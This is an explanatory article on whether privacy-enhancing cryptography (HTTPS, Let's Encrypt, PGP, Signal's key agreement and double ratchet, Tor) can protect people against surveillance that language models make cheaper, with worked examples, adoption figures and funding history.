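# Can privacy-enhancing cryptography keep up with AI-enabled surveillance?

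## What encryption can hide and what AI makes cheap to find out

Privacy-enhancing cryptography uses mathematical techniques to let people send, store, use or prove things about data while revealing less of it. The best-known technique is encryption, which turns readable data (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) that only the holder of a secret key can unscramble. Privacy-enhancing cryptography is part of a wider class of privacy technology, which also includes tools that use no cryptography, such as browser settings that block tracking or software that alters a photo to hinder face recognition. All of these tools are meant to limit surveillance, which is the systematic collection and analysis of data about people by a state, a company or an individual.

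For most of the history of surveillance, analysis was the expensive part. People had to listen to the tapes and read the letters, and there were never enough people to do it all. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do a good deal of that work. Encryption now matters more, because a message that somebody collected but nobody had time to read used to be fairly private in practice.

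### Collecting, linking and interpreting

Surveillance has three stages, and they have not become cheap at the same time. Collecting means getting hold of data, such as a phone call, a month of location records or the footage from a street camera. Linking means establishing that records from different places concern the same person, and it is called re-identification when it puts a name to records that had none. Interpreting means working out what the records show, such as what two callers were planning or whether an angry message was a joke.

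Collecting data on people became cheap before analysing it did, and it didn't require language models. Following someone used to mean paying a person to walk behind them. Now, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier observed in *AI and Spying* (2026), phones log their owners' locations, card companies log purchases, messaging services log who talks to whom, and cheap storage lets companies keep all of it. States collect on a similar scale. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a July 2026 analysis of American intelligence law, describes a programme codenamed SOMALGET, under which the US National Security Agency (NSA) recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each call's content for 30 days.

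No agency could listen to everything it recorded. Schneier's argument rests on this gap between collecting conversations and understanding them. Keyword filters were crude and a person still had to make sense of each conversation, so the number of analysts limited how many people an agency could listen to. A language model can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and its owner can run as many copies as the budget allows. It can also process old recordings, so an agency that becomes interested in someone in December can go back through every call it has stored since January.

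The most concrete official comparison comes from the UK government's June 2026 announcement of a national centre for AI in policing, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. It reported that, in an early trial, software reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in 3 hours, which led to an early guilty plea. One officer watching at normal speed, 40 hours a week, would need 20 weeks. The ratio of roughly 270 to 1 probably overstates the software's advantage, since officers skip through dull footage, and the government did not publish how long people spent checking the results or what the software missed. But even if the real speedup were only a tenth as large, the job would take about 30 hours instead of 20 weeks, and a search that police once reserved for kidnappings would start to look practical for burglaries.

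Other British figures also suggest that AI saves investigators time, though on a smaller scale. The comparison is with manual work. The UK government explained in *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* that officers process by hand every file that could be relevant to an investigation and write a summary of each. In a February 2026 letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Lord Katz (2026) estimated the saving from a single transcription tool at 33,000 investigator hours. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, equated 6 million hours with 3,000 full-time officers in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*. At that rate, 33,000 hours is between 16 and 17 officers working for a year. These figures come from a government promoting its own programme, so they are better evidence that AI saves time than of how much it saves.

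AI has also sped up linking. A background check mostly involves gathering scattered records about one person and deciding whether they fit together. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports this speedup at the US agency that vets people for security clearances, whose staff want AI to make many tiny decisions and bring the result to a human. At the NSA, software already handles speaker identification (linking a voice to a person) and translation (a first step in interpreting) across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity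 directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that volume had always been a problem and that analysts would soon use AI to weigh scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks it takes today.

Some linking was easy long before language models. Schneier gives the example of searching structured location records for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and switch on again an hour later while moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting. An ordinary database query can do this. Language models extend linking and interpretation to unstructured material such as free text, speech, slang and hints. Just Security notes that the NSA had sophisticated search tools by 2013, and says the new element is matching on meaning. An analyst could ask a model who is organising a protest and get the name of someone whose own messages never contain the word "protest".

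Jones conceded that AI "will never have a zero-error rate" and recalled a West Midlands case in which a model invented a football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the invention influenced the police force's decisions. Schneier replies that human analysts miss things too, and that the software improves every year. The Cipher Brief piece raises a better objection, that an analyst may receive a correlation in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for someone to validate the sources. AI has therefore sped up the first pass much more than the checked conclusion. That difference matters a lot for a prosecution. For a watcher who only wants a list of people worth a closer look, the first pass may be enough, and its errors harm the people wrongly listed.

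Evidence about intelligence agencies is thinner than about police. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study by the British campaign group Privacy International, concludes that agencies appear to use AI to map relationships and to track and predict movement, but its researchers had to infer this from leaks, procurement notices and public speeches.

### Keys, and how two strangers agree on one

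Encryption works against the first stage. People can still copy data from a cable or a server, but they get only ciphertext. Good ciphertext looks like random digits, so even a model that can summarise a million conversations in an afternoon can't summarise them from the ciphertext.

A key is a long secret number. The sender's device uses the key to scramble the message with a published procedure, called a cipher, and the receiver's device uses the same key to reverse it. The procedure can be public because the message stays hidden as long as the key is secret. A common key length is 128 binary digits, which allows about 340 billion billion billion billion keys. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all.

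Two people who want to use a cipher must first share a key, and if they send it over the same line as the messages, anyone listening gets the key too. Governments used to send keys on paper lists carried by couriers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a shared secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Much of the key exchange on the internet is based on their method, which is simple enough to do by hand with small numbers.

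The two people are Alice and Bob, and the eavesdropper is Eve. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, p = 23, and a base, g = 5. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, written as "mod 23".

- Alice picks a secret number, 6, and computes 5^6 = 15,625. The remainder after dividing by 23 is 8. She sends 8 to Bob.
- Bob picks a secret number, 15, and computes 5^15 mod 23, which is 19. He sends 19 to Alice.
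- Alice raises Bob's number to her own secret: 19^6 mod 23 = 2.
- Bob raises Alice's number to his own secret: 8^15 mod 23 = 2.

Alice and Bob now both hold the number 2, which neither of them sent. Their numbers match because Alice computed (5^15)^6 and Bob computed (5^6)^15, and both equal 5^90. Eve has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying the two public values does not give her the key, because it adds the secret exponents instead of multiplying them. She would get 8 × 19 = 152, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 23.

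Eve wants to work back from 8 to Alice's secret 6. With numbers this small, she can compute successive powers of 5 and get the remainders 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, reaching the answer on the sixth try. The remainders jump about, so she can't tell from them whether she is getting close. Real systems that use this version of the method should use a prime p of at least 2,048 binary digits, which is more than 600 decimal digits. The list of powers then has far more entries than the universe has atoms. Alice's work stays easy because a computer can reach an enormous power in a few thousand steps by squaring repeatedly. Eve has faster methods than going down the list, but nobody has published one that finishes in a practical time on an ordinary computer when p is that large and well chosen.

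Running this calculation backwards is called the discrete logarithm problem. Its difficulty is a well-tested but unproven assumption. A sufficiently large quantum computer would solve the problem quickly, so cryptographers are moving to post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist such machines. These replacements carry their own risks. Researchers broke one candidate for key exchange in July 2022.

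The exchange also has a limit that remains however hard the underlying mathematics is. It keeps the key from a listener but does not stop an impostor. Someone who controls the line from the start can run one exchange with Alice while posing as Bob, run another with Bob while posing as Alice, and read the messages before passing them along. Practical systems therefore add digital signatures, which let each side check that a public value came from the right party. They also usually have both devices pick fresh secrets for each session and delete them afterwards. This provides forward secrecy, which answers part of Schneier's worry about surveillance backwards in time, because an agency that recorded the traffic last year and seizes the phone today will not find the old keys on it.

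### Where the data is still readable

Engineers distinguish between data in transit, at rest and in use. Data in transit is moving between machines, and Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind "https" web addresses, protects it on the way. End-to-end encryption gives messages between people stricter protection, because only the devices of the people communicating hold the keys and the service in between cannot read the content. Data at rest sits on a disk or a company's server, where storage encryption protects it from anyone who lacks the key, though the company often has the key. Data in use is data that a computer is working on, and it is the hardest to protect because ordinary software needs plaintext to calculate with. Two techniques try to protect it: homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations directly on ciphertext, and trusted hardware, a processor area built so that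 the machine's operator cannot see what is inside.

Encryption protects a message in transit, but the sender types it in plaintext and the recipient's phone has to decrypt it to display it. Every encrypted conversation is therefore readable on the devices at either end, called endpoints. Spyware on the phone can read it, and so can a partner who knows the passcode or an app with permission to see the screen. The recipient can also forward it to anyone. Governments that hack into smartphones with the help of NSO Group, a spyware company Schneier mentions, don't need to break the encryption.

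The other large gap is metadata, the data about a communication other than its content: who is communicating, when, where and how much. Metadata is much harder to hide than content because a network must know where to deliver a message. In Schneier's comparison, a private detective who bugs your home learns what you said, while one who follows you learns where you went, whom you met and what you bought. Encryption does a lot to protect your conversations but rather little to hide what the second detective learns.

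Encryption can't hide data that the collector receives as plaintext, such as a face on a street, a public comment posted under a false name, or a purchase in a shop's own records. Cheaper linking makes it easier to identify the people behind this data, and researchers can now estimate what it costs to identify one anonymous writer.

### Three watchers and four questions

Whether a tool works depends on who is watching. A state can intercept traffic, buy data, hack a phone, or order a company to hand over what it holds. It can also collect the messages of people it isn't targeting. The NSA had close to 350,000 foreign targets in 2025 under a single American law, and it receives the messages of Americans who were in touch with them. A company usually doesn't need to intercept anything, because its customers send it data when they use its service. A private person, such as a stalker or a former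 partner, has no legal powers and little money but may know the victim's passwords and habits. Private individuals may gain the most from AI, relative to what they could do before. According to MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US*, recent results suggest that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out searches by themselves, could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained intelligence analysts.

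An encrypted connection to a webmail service stops a stranger on the same café network from reading the messages, but the mail company can still read all of them. End-to-end encryption also shuts out the company, but not a former partner who still knows the device's passcode. A state that can't read messages intercepted from a cable may still get them all by putting spyware on the device.

The ten cases, from web encryption to face recognition, vary so much in their technology that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

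- What data does the protection cover? A product that advertises encryption may cover messages but not their backups, or content but not metadata.
- How many people have it without choosing it? Most people never change a default setting. Since a watcher can search stored data years later, those who turn out to need protection often could not have known to switch it on.
- What has somebody publicly broken? A flaw in the mathematics, a bug in one company's code and a hacked phone have very different consequences, and the public record is only a minimum, because agencies that find a weakness have reasons to keep it to themselves.
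- What have governments done about it? Some have imposed compelled access, a legal duty on a provider to be able to hand over readable data. Some have proposed client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption. Others have passed privacy rules, and those can weaken without anyone amending them. American restrictions on searching intercepted messages for a citizen's communications, for example, apply when an analyst types in that person's name or email address, and Just Security points out that a model searching by meaning can find the same person without anyone entering either.

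## Encrypting the web after 2013, and what paid for it

In the early 1990s the United States government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and American companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Americans could use any encryption at home, but software firms disliked maintaining two versions of every product, so the export rules weakened much of what people used inside the country too. Exported software was usually limited to 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, few enough for computers of the time to search. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez recovered the key to one export-grade Netscape browser session in eight days, mostly on about 120 idle workstations.

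At home, the Clinton administration tried to persuade people to use encryption that police could unlock. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a telephone component that used a strong cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own permanent key, to be split between two government agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent out the key for that call, encrypted with its permanent key. Police with legal authority could combine the two halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data containing the encrypted call key. A user could forge that data by trial and error and keep the strong cipher while shutting the police out. Buying the chip was voluntary, hardly anybody outside the government did so, and the scheme had failed by 1996.

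The export rules lasted longer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written, but the rules required him to get a licence first. He sued, with help from a volunteer lawyer, Cindy Cohn, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Richman (2026), in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*, traces the routine use of encryption today to their victory, when the court held that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. That probably gives the case too much credit, and Richman writes for the EFF, which helped bring it. The appeals court withdrew its 1999 ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before they decided it. American software companies had also lobbied hard for the change, because foreign competitors were selling strong encryption that the rules kept them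 from exporting.

In 2015, researchers found that many servers still accepted export-grade encryption even though the export rules behind it had ended, and that someone able to alter traffic could make an up-to-date browser use this weak encryption.

### Why most of the web was still readable in 2013

American companies could sell strong encryption almost anywhere from 2000, but in 2013 most web pages still travelled unencrypted. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's ordinary protocol, HTTP, had existed since the mid-1990s. It stops people on the network from reading a page or altering it unnoticed, and it lets the browser check that it has reached the right server (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*).

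That last check needs a certificate, a small file in which a company or nonprofit called a certificate authority vouches for a site's public key. Before 2015, getting one was mostly a manual process and often an expensive one, as Let's Encrypt (2025) recalled in a conference talk. Owners of sites with no logins or payments had little reason to get one, and many lacked the technical skill to request a certificate, let alone install it, according to Increment. Owners also paid for the certificates, though most of the privacy went to their visitors. Aertsen's (2016) master's thesis, *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, blamed complexity and bad economic incentives for the delay in adopting HTTPS.

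In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. The documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying internet traffic in bulk from fibre-optic cables. That October *The Washington Post* reported that the two agencies had also tapped the private links within Google's and Yahoo's data-centre networks, where much of the traffic was unencrypted.

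The Internet Engineering Task Force, the largely volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, responded in May 2014 with RFC 7258, a short document by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig entitled *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, for conduct that subverts what the communicating parties intend without their agreement. The watcher's motive makes no difference under this definition, so engineers did not have to settle whether the NSA was protecting anyone. They had to treat mass interception as they would treat interception by a thief, and be ready to explain how a new protocol dealt with it. The document bound only protocol designers and could not make websites switch to HTTPS.

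### How a site gets a certificate automatically

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, was announced in November 2014 and issued its first widely trusted certificate in September 2015. A group at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and another at the University of Michigan and the EFF had joined forces on the idea by May 2013, a few weeks before the first story on the Snowden disclosures. Its parent is the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a California nonprofit.

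The main idea of Let's Encrypt's founders was to issue certificates without human involvement. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, argued that automation saves site owners work and removes configuration mistakes that lead to security problems. Servers request certificates through a protocol called ACME, which other certificate authorities can also use.

1. A small program on the web server opens an account with Let's Encrypt and asks for a certificate for a domain, say example.org.
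2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random token. The program must put it somewhere that only the person controlling the domain could, either in a file at a set address on the site or in the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book.
3. Let's Encrypt looks for the token from several points on the internet, so that an impostor who has hijacked one network route can't pass the test.
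4. The program sends the public key that the site will use. Let's Encrypt puts the key, the domain name and an expiry date in a file and signs it. That file is the certificate.
5. The program installs the certificate and repeats the exchange before it expires.

When someone visits the site, the browser checks the signature against its list of trusted authorities, then uses the public key to confirm that the site's half of the key exchange is genuine. This protection depends on the listed authorities being trustworthy. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) describes how false certificates in the name of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, let eavesdroppers impersonate Gmail. A new authority is not on the list at first, so Let's Encrypt had an established company, IdenTrust, vouch for it.

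The certificate proves control of a domain and nothing more. A fraudster who owns a lookalike address can get one in seconds.

Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, and the default will fall to 45 days by February 2028. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen certificate, which an authority can't easily cancel. They would be impractical with manual renewal, but they are now normal. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) scanned the million most popular sites and found that 77% of certificates followed the 90-day pattern.

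### How far HTTPS spread, and what it cost

Browser makers measure HTTPS by the share of page loads that use it, and the results differ by browser. The Firefox figures below come from ISRG's *10 years* (2025) and a Let's Encrypt announcement reproduced in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt*. The Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), except the November 2016 figure, which comes from Google (2016).

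| Period | Firefox, worldwide | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| About 2014–15 | below 30% | 30–45% |
| 2016–17 | 58% (June 2017) | more than half (desktop, November 2016) |
| 2020 | 81% | 95–99% |
| Late 2025 | about 80% | 95–99% |

The share of page loads that were encrypted when Let's Encrypt began is uncertain. ISRG's annual report (2025) put it at 39%, which doesn't match ISRG's own Firefox graph. The share also depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagined two people who each open a search page over HTTPS and then the same nine unencrypted results. One opens every result in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other keeps pressing the back button, which reloads the search page each time, so 50% are encrypted. The main finding still holds, since every series at least doubled in about five years and then went flat.

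Private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router or a company's internal site, probably explain the gap between the browsers in 2025. Thompson and colleagues found that these addresses were by far the largest source of unencrypted loads in Chrome. On Linux, the HTTPS share was 84% with them and nearly 97% without them. ISRG suspects they also explain the fifth of Firefox loads that are unencrypted, but says it knows little about those loads.

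Let's Encrypt was cheap. Its 2017 budget was $2.61 million for about 46 million sites, or 5.7 cents per site per year. In 2024, ISRG spent $7.93 million on all its projects, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*, and Let's Encrypt reached 500 million domains that November (ISRG, 2024), which works out to 1.6 cents per domain. Only 50.8% of ISRG's spending in the first ten months of 2025 went to Let's Encrypt. If the share was similar in 2024, the cost was 0.8 cents per domain, or about a cent with some of the administration and fundraising included. By late 2025, Let's Encrypt was serving 762 million sites.

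From 2014 to the end of 2020, by which time HTTPS use had levelled off, ISRG's filings total $16.1 million. The NSA's budget request for 2013, which Snowden also leaked, was $10.8 billion. At that rate, the agency would have spent $16 million about every 13 hours. The comparison understates the cost of encrypting the web, because Let's Encrypt's accounts leave out the work of browser makers, hosting companies and millions of site administrators.

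Private money paid for most of this work. The first five sponsors were Mozilla, the EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust, and Google's Chrome team joined them. In 2025 corporate sponsorship brought in 40% of ISRG's income, grants 24% and donations 23%. Public money plays a smaller part. For example, ISRG announced a €1 million grant from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to help Let's Encrypt prepare for post-quantum cryptography. ISRG's finances are thin for its scale. In 2023 it spent $2.65 million more than it received and finished the year with net assets equal to about five months' spending.

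### Money, defaults or browser pressure

The title of Michigan Engineering's *How Let's Encrypt doubled the percentage of secure websites in four years* (2019) gives the project all the credit for the increase. Josh Aas, the project's executive director, claims only a leading role.

The timing supports Aas. Chrome's HTTPS share was already rising in July 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt issued anything. Much of the early growth came from very large sites, which could always afford a certificate. Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* reported that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default in 2017, up from 37 a year earlier. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) observed that most page visits were encrypted only because a minority of popular sites supported it. Free certificates can't explain much of the growth among large sites. They matter for the many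 small sites, most of which did not support HTTPS in February 2017.

Meanwhile, browser makers and others were pushing websites to abandon plain HTTP. Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in search results in 2014, and the White House told federal agencies to adopt HTTPS in 2015. In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome started warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page, and in 2018 Chrome labelled all unencrypted pages "Not secure". But people overlook these labels, which appear only after the data has gone out. Chrome therefore now asks for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site, a change that *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced for all users in October 2026. The Chrome team is also using warnings to push the post-quantum upgrade. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections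 Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets a deadline of 15 March 2027, after which sites that depend on one older type of signing key will trigger a full-page warning.

Nobody ran an experiment that separates the effect of browser warnings from that of free certificates, but the traffic that remains unencrypted comes close to one. A router's settings page gets the same "Not secure" label as any other HTTP page, but its maker can't easily obtain a trusted certificate, because thousands of homes use the same private address and a certificate authority has no single owner to check. These pages still use HTTP despite the label. Some large companies, by contrast, could get free certificates but still used HTTP to forward visitors to an encrypted page. The forwarding was too quick for a label to appear, so no visitor complained, and Thompson and colleagues found that many of these companies had never given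 the switch any attention.

Free certificates and browser pressure both seem to have been necessary. Google seems unlikely to have put a warning on every hobbyist's page while certificates cost money, and the Chrome team says that high adoption allowed it to consider stricter measures.

Some website builders then made encryption the default. When Squarespace and Shopify connected their systems to Let's Encrypt, their customers got HTTPS without asking for it, which helped push Let's Encrypt past a million certificates a day in September 2018. Visitors didn't have to do anything either, because their browsers already supported HTTPS.

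### Email, where users had to do the work

Encrypted email predates the encrypted web. Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and its end-to-end encryption is stronger than HTTPS. But each user has to create a pair of keys, publish one, keep the other secret, and obtain and verify the public key of every correspondent.

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, a 1999 paper by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, tested whether ordinary people could encrypt their email. Twelve experienced email users each played a political campaign volunteer who had to send a secret plan to teammates. They had 90 minutes with PGP 5.0, which had a polished graphical interface. Four of the 12 managed to sign and encrypt the message correctly. Three accidentally sent the secret in plaintext. Seven encrypted it with their own public key, so their teammates couldn't open it. The sample was small, but the participants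 made similar mistakes, which came more from confusion about paired keys than from the layout of the interface.

Sixteen years later Scott Ruoti and colleagues gave a newer PGP tool, Mailvelope, to ten pairs of people. One pair succeeded.

The best evidence on actual use of email encryption comes from a 2022 paper by Christian Stransky and colleagues, which examined 27 years of email records at Leibniz University Hannover. Senders had encrypted about 49,000 of the 81.6 million messages, or 0.06%. Only 5.46% of the university's 37,000 users had ever used PGP or its main rival, S/MIME. One university can't represent the world, although one with technical staff and its own support desk should, if anything, have above-average use.

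PGP was free from the start, so price can't explain why it spread less widely than HTTPS. A site owner who adopts HTTPS protects every visitor at once, even those who know nothing about encryption keys, but someone who installs PGP gains nothing until a correspondent installs it too.

### Who pays for Signal and Tor

Messaging apps later solved the problem of managing encryption keys by doing it for the user. The most influential of them, Signal, was partly publicly funded at the start. Between 2013 and 2016 its developer, Open Whisper Systems, received about $3 million from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances to support internet freedom. WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption method for more than a billion users, so a fairly small amount of public money helped protect them too.

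Signal now relies on private money. In 2018 Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, helped set up the nonprofit Signal Foundation, and by the end of that year he had lent it about $105 million interest-free. In late 2023 the foundation estimated that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025. Its servers and other infrastructure were costing $14 million a year, including $6 million for the text messages that confirm new users' phone numbers. Let's Encrypt spends a fraction of this because it communicates with each site's software for only a few seconds every couple of months, whereas Signal carries every message and call.

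Tor protects metadata, which neither HTTPS nor PGP hides. It passes a person's web traffic through three volunteer-run computers, called relays, so that no single relay reveals both who is browsing and what they are visiting. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the method in the 1990s, and the American government continued to fund it. Government money made up about 80% of the Tor Project's $2 million budget in 2012 and 35% of its $7.3 million budget in the 2023–24 financial year.

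That dependence became dangerous in March 2025, when President Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which finances the Open Technology Fund, to shrink to its legal minimum. The agency cancelled the fund's grant the next day. The fund supported Tor and Let's Encrypt, among other projects. It sued, and the agency withdrew the cancellation later that month, but the dispute over payments continued. Signal no longer needed the fund's money, but it is vulnerable because it owes so much to one donor.

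### Differential investment

Web encryption is a favourite example for people who believe that society can choose the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the risks from other technologies. In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues turned this into advice for research funders, identifying three kinds of technology worth advancing early: those that make a risky technology safer, defend against it, or replace it. HTTPS fits the last two because it protects against interception and replaces HTTP, which sends traffic unencrypted.

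In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more combative name, "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defensive, though he also uses it for decentralised and democratic. He argued that the pursuit of profit alone will not produce enough defensive technology. Differential investment means deliberately funding protective technologies so that they outpace harmful ones. Governments do this too, as when the US defence research agency pays for homomorphic encryption.

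The history of certificates supports Buterin on profit. Commercial authorities sold them for about twenty years and left most of the web unencrypted, and then a nonprofit with a few dozen staff became the largest issuer in the world. This history is weaker evidence for planning. Engineers had finished the hard mathematics decades earlier, so the money paid for deployment, and a funder could see fairly exactly what was missing. Choosing which unproven defence against AI-enabled surveillance to support today is much harder. The social scientist David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can steer a technology while it is young but can't foresee its effects, and that by the time they see the effects, it is hard to change.

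Critics also ask who decides which technology is dangerous. The Clinton administration had its own version of differential development. It saw encryption in the hands of criminals and foreign states as the threat, so it slowed the spread of strong encryption through export rules and promoted the Clipper chip as the safe replacement. Police forces that can't read a suspect's messages still make that argument. The principle can't settle the dispute without a prior view about whether surveillance or secrecy does more harm.

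### What HTTPS leaves visible

A defence can also succeed yet leave people about as exposed as before, if watchers can look elsewhere. With HTTPS, someone on the network still sees the addresses of both computers, the time, and the length of each encrypted record, from which researchers have inferred some features of the content. In most connections, the browser also sends the site's name in plaintext before encryption starts. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name, but only where both the browser and the site use it.

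DNS queries, which turn a site's name into an address, reveal the same information. Browsers have begun to encrypt queries between the user's device and the server that looks up the answer, but ISRG reports that queries from that server to the one holding the domain's records remain almost entirely unencrypted.

Even the certificate system revealed who was visiting which site, because browsers used to ask the certificate authority whether a site's certificate was still valid. At the start of 2025 Let's Encrypt was answering more than four billion of these requests a day. It kept no record of them, but it could not know whether other authorities did the same, and in August 2025 it shut the service down.

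The largest gap in web encryption is that the company running a site can read whatever its visitors send.

It is hard to prove that surveillance moved to these sources, but one kind of network tracking did end. From 2012 the American carrier Verizon inserted an identifying code into its mobile customers' web requests. The code let advertisers recognise those customers, but it worked only on unencrypted traffic. Advertisers went on tracking the same people through websites and apps.

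The best public figures on intelligence agencies concern Section 702, the law under which the NSA targets foreigners with the help of American companies. The NSA had 89,138 targets under this law in 2013 and close to 350,000 in 2025, so the number grew nearly fourfold while the web became encrypted. A declassified court opinion from 2011 shows that about 91% of the internet communications the NSA collected under the law already came directly from providers, and only about 9% from cables. On that evidence, the NSA had largely moved from tapping cables to asking companies for data before HTTPS spread, at least in this programme, although the growth in targets alone would fit a later shift. Agencies' collection from cables outside the United States, where encryption should have reduced their access most, falls under other rules, and no government publishes comparable numbers for it.

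## End-to-end encrypted messaging: who has it and what it leaves visible

HTTPS alone lets the company that runs a messaging service read everything sent through it. For private conversations, that company is often Meta, which owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In June 2022, police in Norfolk, Nebraska, served Meta with a warrant for the Facebook messages of a teenager and her mother, who had discussed abortion pills. Meta handed over the messages, and both women later served time. If the messages had been end-to-end encrypted, Meta would have had only ciphertext to hand over.

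Most encrypted messages people send today use the Signal protocol, which Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike developed for the app that became Signal. WhatsApp and Messenger also use it. The protocol solves two problems that the simple key exchange between Alice and Bob does not: Bob may be offline when Alice first writes, and somebody may steal a key later.

### First contact

In the hand-worked exchange, Alice and Bob each had to send the other a number before either could encrypt anything. A messaging app can't wait for that. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) describes how Signal lets Bob do his half of the exchange in advance.

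1. Bob's phone creates a long-term identity key and a supply of "prekeys", which are ready-made halves of a key exchange. It uploads the public part of each to the app's server, signing some of them with the identity key, and keeps the private parts.
2. When Alice wants to write to Bob, her phone downloads his identity key and a few of his prekeys and checks the signatures. Some prekeys work only once, and the server deletes each of those after giving it out.
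3. Alice's phone makes a throwaway key and runs three or four key exchanges that combine her identity key and the throwaway key with Bob's various keys. It adds a secret from a post-quantum exchange, which protects against an eavesdropper who stores the ciphertext until a quantum computer exists, and mixes everything into one shared secret.
4. Her phone sends the first message, with the public values Bob needs. When Bob's phone comes back online it repeats the calculation from its own side, gets the same secret, and deletes the one-time private keys it used.

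The identity keys tie the secret to Alice and Bob, because nobody else can do their part of the calculation. The throwaway and one-time keys provide forward secrecy because they are deleted after use. Someone who steals both identity keys next year can't recompute this year's secret without them.

The weak point is that Alice gets Bob's identity key from the server. If the server's operator were dishonest or acting under a secret order, the server could send her its own key and intercept the messages. Kret and Schmidt say that people who don't check each other's keys have no cryptographic guarantee of who is at the other end. Both apps therefore show a code that two people can compare when they meet, though most users have probably never opened that screen. Since 2023, WhatsApp has kept a public log of keys that the app can check automatically, so a swapped key would leave a trace.

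### A new key for each message

After first contact, the two phones keep changing keys. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) specifies two mechanisms for this, called ratchets after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

One mechanism changes the key for every message. Each phone holds a "chain key" and puts it through a one-way function that produces both a key for this message and the next chain key. The phone uses the message key once, then deletes it and the old chain key. Nobody knows how to run the function backwards, so a thief who steals today's chain key can't work out yesterday's message keys.

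That alone would let the thief read every later message. The other mechanism deals with this by running a fresh key exchange as the conversation goes back and forth. Every message carries a public value, and when a reply arrives with a new one, the phone makes a new private key and mixes the result of the exchange into the chain.

Suppose Eve records all the ciphertext and, just after Alice sends her second message, briefly gets into Alice's phone and copies the keys.

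| Message | Can Eve decrypt her recording of it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's 1st and 2nd | No | Alice's phone has deleted those keys |
| Alice's 3rd | Yes | Eve can run the copied chain key forwards |
| Bob's reply | Yes | It depends on a private key that Eve copied |
| Alice's 4th, after the reply | No | Alice's phone has made a new private key |

So a single theft exposes a few messages in the middle of a conversation. This protection holds only if Eve then returns to passive listening. If she stays active, she can impersonate Alice, insert her own keys into the conversation, or tamper with the phone's random numbers to predict future keys. Perrin and colleagues call the effect of such a compromise on later messages devastating and advise replacing the keys at once.

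Forward secrecy stops someone who has the recording and the phone's current keys from reading Alice's first message, but it doesn't stop someone holding her unlocked phone. The phone has deleted the key to that message but usually still displays the message, because people like to keep their chat history.

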